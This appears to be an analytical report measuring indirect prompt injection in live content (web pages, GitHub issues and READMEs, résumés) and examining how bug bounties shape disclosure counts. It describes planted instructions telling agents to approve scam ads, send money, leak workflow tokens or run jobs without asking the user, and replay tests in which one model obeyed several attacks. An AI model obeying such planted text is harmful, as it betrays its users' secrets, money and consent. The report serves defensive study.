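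Site operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl instances. More than half of the operators' instances were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Third-party content such as job adverts accounted for 17.6%, and comments and other posts by users for only 1.8%. An operator can put the same line on every page, so the share from users is much higher if each host counts once, at 81 of 285 hosts, or 28%.

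Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instances from all three sources by the aim of the text. One instance can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
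| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

Many of the web page exploits that researchers disclosed aimed to steal data, but data theft is almost absent from the injections found in live content. Nine of the 13 instances asked only for the system prompt. The paper classes disruption as offensive, but disruptive injections usually target programs that copy content from websites, and a site's operator may well see them as self-defence.

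To test whether such text works, the team took 100 different instructions from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text, a format that removes signs that the text was hidden. When models received the server's full response, including headers, the rate was 0.2%. But about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the input was too long, so the low rate doesn't show that the models resisted. The test used no tools, so it shows that planted text can distort a summary, but not that it can make an agent send money or files.

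Google scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. The injections it found included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files.

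Detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase is evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't measure harm. The malicious examples seemed to be mostly experiments or pranks by individual site authors, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025.

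### Cases reported by security companies

Security companies have described individual malicious pages. Their reports don't give the total number of pages checked, so they can't be used to calculate a rate, but some of the cases look much more like crime than most of the text in the large scans.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". Hidden text on the page instructed AI ad reviewers to approve it. The page held 24 separate injection attempts, so it could count as one case or as 24. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system. Other pages contained instructions for an agent to buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal, and one blog contained a request for a model to repeat the name of a vegetable five million times.

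Forcepoint's list is similarly mixed. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. He treats all ten as attacks, though one asks for a poem about corn. Another page's injection is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as a disguise but which could be accurate. A page that asks for a secret key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the answer to a hacking puzzle.

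The PayPal page is in both lists, so adding them together would count it twice. Sewani's Forcepoint list also includes a site with hidden text instructing an AI to send its user there. The wording closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host. If this is the same site, it counts as one case in Sewani's list and 1,262 instances in the larger study.

The clearest criminal cases come from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which covers malicious sites that impersonate legitimate services. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, describes a site that targeted coding assistants by posing as documentation for a nonexistent Python library (a package of reusable code). Infosecurity Magazine's article of the same title as Zscaler's reports that a second campaign impersonated a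 cryptocurrency service, and that both sets of attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

The fake documentation included a request for 0.0012 ETH, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount, so the payments are not evidence that the page deceived an agent.

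Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* draws on the Google and Forcepoint reports to argue that prompt injections targeting AI agents are slowly becoming more common on the web. Forcepoint's ten pages can't show a trend, so the claim depends on Google's percentage.

### GitHub

The November 2026 census by Nakibly and Babo covers about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. About 95.1 million of these make up the full set of public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The rest come from GH Archive, an incomplete record of public GitHub activity, and date back to August 2025. The researchers looked only for text that GitHub doesn't display, which on these surfaces meant HTML comments, so the census leaves out visible instructions.

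Two language models screened the hidden text, and people reviewed what was left. Of the 13,141 items the models kept, 60% contained only text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The models had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks. Reviewers agreed with 32 of those labels and found 11 more attacks under another label, for a total of 43. Without human review, the published count would have been more than 20 times too high.

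The final count was 2,281 pieces of text addressed to AI, about 16 per million items:

| Use | Findings |
|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as the language of a review | 374 |
| Restricting, identifying or trapping agents | 345 |
| Attacks | 43 |

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. A line telling a project's agent to skip a security check is configuration if the project wrote it for its own agent, but an attack if an outsider wrote it. They exclude owners who test their own agents, but include owners who target other people's. For example, one account opened the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, telling any agent that came to fix it to follow the account and star all its projects first. They count these as eleven attacks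 because the agents would belong to other people.

The rule also counts some probable security research. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. The census includes them because these services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell whether the sender is a researcher or a criminal.

The most common aim was to steal an agent's secrets (19 attacks), followed by using the agent for the attacker's purposes (16) and falsifying its decisions (8). Of these 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and 4 in pull requests. None were in comments, though the census covered only a small sample of them. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

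Attacks make up only 2% of the GitHub findings, while more than half of the web instances are labeled offensive. Much of this gap comes from the definitions. The web study classes text by what it asks for and counts promotion as offensive, while the GitHub census puts promotion under steering. Data theft is easier to compare because both studies treat it as hostile. Even if all 13 web cases of data theft came from Common Crawl, the rate would be one per 92 million addresses, compared with one per 7.5 million items on GitHub. The search methods still differ, and a phrase search misses attacks with unusual wording.

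The GitHub data also show how a rise in planted text can be mistaken for a rise in attacks. In new issues and pull requests, findings grew from 7.0 per million in June 2026 to 15.4 in September, mostly because more projects were coordinating their own agents. Monthly attacks from June to September numbered 15, 5, 8 and 4.

### Replaying the 43 attacks

The census could not show whether any of the attacks had worked, so Nakibly and Babo tried them on five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They set up each model as the kind of agent that the attack targeted and gave it imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments, so they could safely record what it tried to do.

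Every model received each item twice, once in full and once without HTML comments. An action counted as obeying the attack only if the model took it when the hidden comments were included and not when they were removed.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), including one only in part. The other four models followed none. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort new issues, a job that suits small, fast models. Luna followed 4 of the 8 attacks meant to falsify a decision but only 4 of the 19 meant to steal secrets.

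Some of the failed attacks still stopped the agent from doing its job. Opus gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Sonnet in 16, compared with 6 and 4 without the hidden text. A project using either model might have kept its secrets but still had an issue left unsorted.

The 19% is not an estimate of how often these attacks succeeded on GitHub, because the models gave one response each, their instructions only approximated those of the real agents, and projects may use older models or extra protections. The researchers mention one case of an agent obeying such an instruction on GitHub itself, and it was harmless. The software project Fleet asks agents that fill in its pull request form to identify themselves, and the agent did so in the pull request the researchers examined.

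An attack can also stay in place after people stop paying attention to it. When the researchers checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Others had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

### Count against rate: issues and READMEs

Nakibly and Babo also searched the READMEs of exactly 2,000,000 repositories, the most-starred on GitHub in June 2026. They found attacks in four. Issues and pull requests therefore have far more attacks, but they also come from a much larger collection. The rate per million items is:

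rate = attacks ÷ items searched × 1,000,000

| | Issues, pull requests and comments | READMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Items searched | 142,716,078 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacks | 43 | 4 |
| Attacks per million items | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| One attack per | 3.3 million items | 500,000 items |

By count, issues, pull requests and comments lead by 43 to 4. By rate, READMEs lead by a factor of between six and seven.

The README figure is uncertain, however, because the four attacks contain only two distinct texts, each of which also appears in a renamed version of the same repository. One told visiting models to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told coding agents to run a long download and training process without asking the user. Counting each text once halves the rate to 1.0 per million. If READMEs had the same rate as issues, two million of them would contain about 0.6 attacks on average, and there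 would be about a one in eight chance of finding two or more. Another 250,000 READMEs from new repositories contained no attacks, but a rate of 2.0 per million would produce only 0.5 on average in a sample of that size.

A README also isn't equivalent to an issue. A repository usually has one main README, which may stay in place for years and reach every visitor's agent. A busy project receives thousands of issues, and each may pass through its agents only once or twice. The README figure covers a single moment, whereas the issue figure covers items created over about a year.

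The count is useful for deciding where to search for live attacks, since a search would find more in issues. Estimating the risk of reading one more item requires the rate, preferably for similar projects, because an average can mislead. At an average of 0.30 attacks per million issues, a project with 10,000 new issues a year would expect about one attack every 330 years, but Google's Gemini CLI project received four between March and August 2026.

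### Résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment software company hireEZ. Its detector looked for text that software could extract from the file but a person could not see, then used a language model to judge whether that text was meant to manipulate screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

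Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, such as a list of skills in white type. The study calls this "data injection", but the count of disclosures excludes it because it gives the model no instruction. The detector also flagged 0.6–0.8% of résumés from late 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches rather than language models.

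The paper's percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or roughly 0.07%, contained explicit instructions, such as a request to recommend the candidate. Reporting that 1% of résumés contain prompt injections would overstate the rate about fourteenfold if only explicit instructions count.

The trend is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but in the longer of the two datasets the share peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share also fell in the other dataset, though the estimated number of flagged résumés there rose because applications grew faster than the share fell.

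Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their manual check found that about 14% of the flags were wrong, which would reduce 2,030 résumés to about 1,750. The detector also missed some résumés with hidden text. A check of 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared found none, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of cleared résumés could still contain hidden text, three times the share flagged. The true figure could therefore be somewhat lower than 1% or well above it.

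The study didn't test whether any of the text helped an applicant. The records contained no hiring decisions, and the researchers avoided experiments on live systems.

### Surfaces that outsiders cannot search

Google chose the web partly because it is easy to observe. Researchers can't crawl other people's mailboxes, calendars, private chats, internal files, support tickets, customer records or assistant memories. Prompts inside links may also leave no public trace when an attacker sends the link privately.

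The web scans also miss some web content. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give crawlers a harmless version, so neither scan would find it. Khodayari and colleagues searched only text, so they would also miss instructions in an image.

The companies that run these services can see far more. A mail provider could count suspicious messages, but its figure would miss any that got past its filters, as EchoLeak did at Microsoft. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the threat to Google's workplace products as constantly changing and not something to solve once. That description explains why a provider keeps working on its defences, but doesn't indicate how many malicious emails arrive.

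Laboratory tests don't show how often injections appear in live content. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, reports a Forcepoint experiment in which hidden text in emails took over one email summariser with no safeguards, but the researchers wrote the emails themselves.

The résumé study used private documents, but hireEZ removed personal details and worked with university researchers on the analysis. A mail or calendar provider could similarly publish counts of planted instructions without releasing any messages.

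### The two records, surface by surface

In the table, a successful attack means one that worked on a real victim's assistant, so tests on models don't qualify.

| Surface | Planted text found | Per million items | Attempted attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 12,075 instances | 10 | 13 requests for data, including the two extra sources; individual fraud cases | Not measured |
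| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 2,281 items | 16 | 43 | Not measured |
| READMEs | 107 repositories | 54 | 4 | Not measured |
| Résumés | About 140 with instructions | About 700 | About 140, to favour the applicant | Not measured |
| Email, calendars, chat, internal files and memory | No figure in these studies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 36 disclosed attacks, seven used web pages and eight used repository content. In live content, the web has more planted text in total, but GitHub has slightly more per item and more attempts to steal data. The GitHub attacks are also more like the disclosed ones. Both use hidden text in issues to target the credentials of agents that projects run, and nine of the 43 name the agent's own tools or output fields. Planted text on web pages is more often meant to disrupt a crawler or promote a site.

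Documents show the largest contrast. A shared document was the sole entry surface for only one of the 36 attacks, but résumés have by far the highest rate of planted instructions in the table. Researchers used documents to make assistants leak data or store false instructions, while applicants planted instructions to get a better assessment. Résumés are also unusual documents because applicants know that software may judge them and can gain from influencing it, so the résumé rate shouldn't be applied to contracts or meeting notes.

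Malicious skills are also more common in public collections than the single disclosed exploit involving skills would suggest. Their rate can't be ranked against the rate for résumés because the scans counted all malicious skills, whether or not they used prompt injection.

We can't make this comparison for email because none of these field studies searched a mailbox. Three of the 36 attacks came in by email alone, and later disclosures added more. The lack of a field figure doesn't mean that such attacks are rare.

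## What the count can and cannot show about attackers' choices

Disclosures are often the only public evidence of how prompt injection works in practice for email, calendars and customer records. Whether a count of them can show where attackers plant text depends on how disclosures come about.

### A model of how disclosures arise

A disclosure requires a product that exposes the surface, a person who tests it, a test that succeeds and a decision to publish. For one surface over a fixed period, the expected number of disclosures is:

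D = N × T × F × P

Here N is the number of products that expose the surface, T is the average days of testing per product, F is the number of findings per day of testing, and P is the chance that someone publishes a finding. The formula does not include the number of real attacks, which can affect the count only indirectly, for example if news of an attack leads more researchers to test the same surface.

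The example below uses invented numbers for two surfaces that attackers use equally often.

| Invented data for one year | Repository issues | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed products (N) | 20 | 20 |
| Days of testing per product (T) | 15 | 5 |
| Findings per day (F) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Findings | 15 | 4 |
| Chance of publication (P) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Expected disclosures (D)** | **9** | **2** |
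| **Real attacks** | **200** | **200** |

Issues produce 4.5 times as many disclosures as customer records. Testing effort accounts for a factor of three, and two smaller factors, 1.25 and 1.2, account for the rest. Between the two, issues receive half of the attacks but 82% of the disclosures, so the disclosure count overstates their share of attacks.

Counts also vary by chance. If disclosures arise independently, a surface that averages two a year will have none in about 14% of years.

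The formula also relies on averages, so it gives too low a total if researchers spend most of their time on the products where flaws are easiest to find. In that case, the total has to be calculated separately for each product and the results added up.

### What bounty programmes accept and pay for

Bug bounties influence what researchers test because they pay for some findings and not others. The large AI companies generally pay for findings that show harm to another user rather than for the injection itself.

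Accounts of the reward programme for AI products that Google launched in October 2025 appear to conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that prompt injection is out of scope. However, OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists qualifying examples that include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Google probably means to exclude injections that only change what a model writes. In its earlier criteria for AI bugs, Google (2023) ruled out incorrect outputs with no feasible path to harm.

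Bounty amounts depend on the product and the type of harm. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Gmail, Drive or Calendar, and up to $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer versions of Copilot and offers up to $30,000 for code injection and up to $12,000 for information disclosure. Flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" may not qualify, which could discourage researchers from testing surfaces where the victim has to cooperate, such as uploaded documents.

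Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, offers $5,000 to $15,000 for making an application run commands, twice what it offers for unauthorised changes to data. Four of the eight applications on its list are coding tools and two are AI browsers. A researcher who wants the larger reward has good reason to target a coding agent by planting text in a repository.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports of third-party prompt injection under a new safety bounty, which requires the attacker's text to hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time. The attack on Grok that worked in 8 of 20 attempts would not have met that threshold against an OpenAI product, though a 40% success rate would still be useful to many criminals.

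Several programmes also stop paying once a weakness is well known. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports of bypasses of Claude Code's command approvals as duplicates, because it was working on a broader fix. Microsoft excludes known flaws and whole categories of flaws for which it is investigating broad mitigations. Researchers then have less reason to test weaknesses that attackers can still use, so disclosures may fall before the risk does.

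### How unevenly researchers test products

Live hacking events concentrate effort on whatever the organiser selects. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google paid about $55,000 for more than 150 reports, or less than $400 each. A week-long, well-funded event can therefore add more to a count than months of ordinary reporting.

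Microsoft's bug bounties have covered its two main assistants unequally. The consumer Copilot programme, under various names, has been open since October 2023. The programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only for participants in a live event. Workplace findings may also have earned rewards at other times, since ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* describes a newer policy of rewarding some research outside the usual programmes. It also reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers in the latest year, up from 344. Those figures cover all Microsoft products, but a 63% rise in paid researchers could raise disclosure counts without any change in attackers' behaviour.

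Surfaces also differ in how easily a researcher can set up a test. A web page can be a file on the researcher's own computer. A researcher with two GitHub accounts can play both attacker and maintainer, and testing the consumer Copilot requires only a personal account. Workplace systems are harder to set up. Greshake and colleagues tested email only on a mock application because they lacked access to a real one. Testing a lead form requires a Salesforce organisation with an agent that processes the leads.

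A criminal doesn't bear all the costs of building a test system, because someone who fills in a company's public form is using an agent the company has already bought and configured. These costs can therefore keep a surface's disclosure count low without protecting it from attack.

The number of findings per day of testing is the hardest factor to estimate, because researchers seldom publish how many hours they spent or which attempts failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Success rates don't measure findings per day, but if most determined tests of coding agents succeed, the number of disclosures depends mainly on how many people test them and publish the results.

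### Paid findings without a CVE or an advisory

Comment and Control, the attack on three agents in GitHub workflows, shows that a serious finding can leave no official record. Aonan Guan reported the flaw in Claude Code Security Review to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, paid him $100 in November and added to its documentation. GitHub first dismissed his Copilot finding as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid for the Gemini finding too. The Next Web reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

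The attack accounts for three of the 2026 entries only because Guan published it himself that April. A count based on CVEs would include none of them. Vulnerability scanners also would not have warned users who had pinned their workflows to an older version.

The $100 payment is less odd given Anthropic's rules, at least in the May 2026 version. They set that sum for reports that lead to a change in documentation, and treat flaws in GitHub Actions as non-core unless they affect a core asset. A low payment therefore doesn't show that a flaw is minor, but it gives the next researcher little reason to spend a month on the same kind of agent.

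Bounty terms also control when a finding becomes public. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing anything. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, require researchers to keep a submission confidential until Microsoft fixes the flaw and to withhold exploit details for another 30 days. A researcher who sets a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. These terms probably favour disclosure of exploits on surfaces that can be fixed quickly, such as links, whereas an injection that relies on ordinary emails may stay confidential for much longer.

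A reporting channel can close for reasons unrelated to attackers. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme on 1 October 2026, after a surge of automated and mostly invalid reports. Google promised an update in early 2027. If disclosures about its open-source projects decline before then, the closure is a more likely cause than safer software.

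### The case for using disclosures as a guide

Neither researchers nor criminals can use a surface that no product reads. When coding agents began to read issues, both groups gained the same opportunity. The number of exposed products should therefore push disclosures and attacks in the same direction, even if the other factors don't.

A disclosure also proves that a route worked against a real product with its defences switched on. Attackers can read the public write-up too, and it saves them much of the work of finding a route themselves. The write-up stays useful to them wherever customers still run old versions, which is more likely if the vendor published no advisory.

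Some live attacks closely resemble disclosed ones. Guan's attack on Copilot hid instructions in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue. In July 2026 someone posted what looked like an ordinary bug report as an issue on Google's Gemini CLI project. Nakibly and Babo found a hidden comment in the issue, addressed to the project's agent for detecting duplicate issues and meant to make that agent expose the workflow's access token. The attack's surface, carrier and aim all match published research.

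### Whether live attacks followed publication

If attackers take their methods from disclosures, each type of attack should appear after its first write-up. The GitHub census lists all 43 attacks found in issues and pull requests, with dates, which allows a rough test.

| Route | Disclosure | First attack in the census | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue read by any agent | GitHub MCP, 26 May 2025 | 6 October 2025 | The data begin in late August 2025 |
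| Issue aimed at a project's own agent | Comment and Control, April 2026 | 7 March 2026 | The author may have been a researcher |
| Pull request aimed at a project's own agent | Comment and Control, April 2026 | 1 June 2026 | The full collection of pull requests began that day |

The gap of more than four months after the GitHub MCP write-up is consistent with attackers copying it, but the data would not include an attack from June 2025. By contrast, five attacks aimed at a project's own agents had appeared by the end of March 2026, before Guan's disclosure, though other researchers had written about similar weaknesses.

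The date of the first pull request attack is an artefact of how the data was collected. Nakibly and Babo found that attack on 1 June 2026, the day their own complete collection began. The archive they used for earlier months has no text from pull request descriptions after 9 October 2025. The count was 11 attacks up to May and 32 from June to September, but for the same reason this rise doesn't show that Guan's write-up inspired anyone.

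Copied wording would be stronger evidence than dates that attackers reuse published prompts. Google's web scan found little use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, though a search for known phrases could have missed a prompt like EchoLeak's. The scan is still the most direct test so far, and it is evidence against widespread copying on the web, at least up to February 2026.

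Attackers also seem slow to adopt the carriers that researchers prefer. Many demonstrations, including the attack through a doctored OpenAI skill, use invisible Unicode characters. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs had hidden text for AI systems, Nakibly and Babo found that 105 used HTML comments and one used invisible characters. Only four of the 107 were attacks, so this is better evidence about people who hide text in general than about attackers.

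### Different aims, different choices

Criminals want a return, and they often get it through scale. Google's researchers expect attackers to weigh cost against benefit, and they think unreliable AI systems made injection a poor investment in the past. A simple version of the calculation is:

profit = assistants reached × success rate × value per success − cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50,000 agents read a fake documentation page, and the 0.5% that obey it send $5 each. The page brings in $1,250 before costs. OpenAI's bounty would pay nothing for an attack with that success rate, and no conference is likely to want a talk about it. A researcher gets more from a new exploit chain that defeats several protections in one well-known product, but that chain may be worth little to a criminal if the vendor can block it within days.

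Researchers and thieves have different incentives, which can affect the surfaces they choose as well as their methods. Bounties for exploits that run commands reward researchers for work on coding agents, while a thief may earn more from surfaces that many assistants read and few people inspect. No public data show how thieves choose surfaces.

Another, less worrying explanation for the resemblance between live attacks and disclosures is that some of the same people may be behind both. Nakibly and Babo could check the accounts behind 35 of the 43 attacks. Most were well established, with a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, and only two were less than a month old. Several attacks targeted projects with public bug bounties. Criminals can have established accounts too, but many of these attackers could well be researchers hoping for a reward. If so, bounty rules also influence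 the live record, so that record can't serve as an independent check on the count of disclosures.

### Whether few incidents mean good defences

According to ReversingLabs, both OWASP and Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, attribute the low number of public prompt injection incidents to good defences. Under-reporting or a lack of attempts would produce the same low number. In the invented example below, each of these three explanations leads to five public incidents.

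| Invented explanation | Attempts | Share blocked | Successful attacks | Share made public | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Under-reporting | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Few attempts | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Vendors could use their logs to check whether attackers make many attempts, but a filter records only what it catches, so the logs would not show whether reported incidents are few because defences are strong or because successful attacks go unreported. Finding out requires searching for unreported successes, for instance by examining a random sample of accounts for unexplained messages, file transfers or saved memories. A company could also plant harmless test injections and measure how many its staff notice. If staff miss nearly all of them, a low incident count is little evidence of how well the defences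 work.

The public evidence is mixed. Most models resisted every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay, and one platform removes HTML comments before its agent sees them, so some defences work. But targeted projects seldom deleted the attacks, which suggests that maintainers rarely notice them. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect attacks. Patel's explanation may be right for the best-defended products, but the incident count alone can't confirm it.

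### Claims a reader might draw from the count

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text planted on many kinds of surface can take over deployed assistants | Supported | The 36 attacks used 11 kinds of surface, and all 11 remain without the most prolific researcher's attacks |
| A disclosed route worked on the named product when the researcher tested it | Supported | The inclusion rules require a demonstrated effect |
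| Disclosures through repository content grew once researchers had coding agents to test | Supported | The 2026 list shows the same pattern, although August 2025 exaggerates the rise |
| Repository content is the most common surface among disclosures | Weakly supported | The ranking changes with the grouping, the unit and one researcher's choice of products |
| Real attackers use some of the routes that researchers disclose | Weakly supported | Live attacks on GitHub are similar, but researchers may have written some of them |
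| Attackers learn their methods from disclosures | Unsupported | The dates are too incomplete, and Google found little copying on the web |
| Attackers prefer repositories to email | Unsupported | No field study has searched mailboxes, and testing effort differs between the two |
| A surface with few disclosures is safe | Unsupported | Researchers may not have tested it, or may be unable to publish |
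| A fall in disclosures means that attackers have moved on | Unsupported | Vendors stop paying for known weaknesses and sometimes close reporting channels |
| Few public incidents prove that defences work | Unsupported | Under-reporting or a lack of attempts would look the same |
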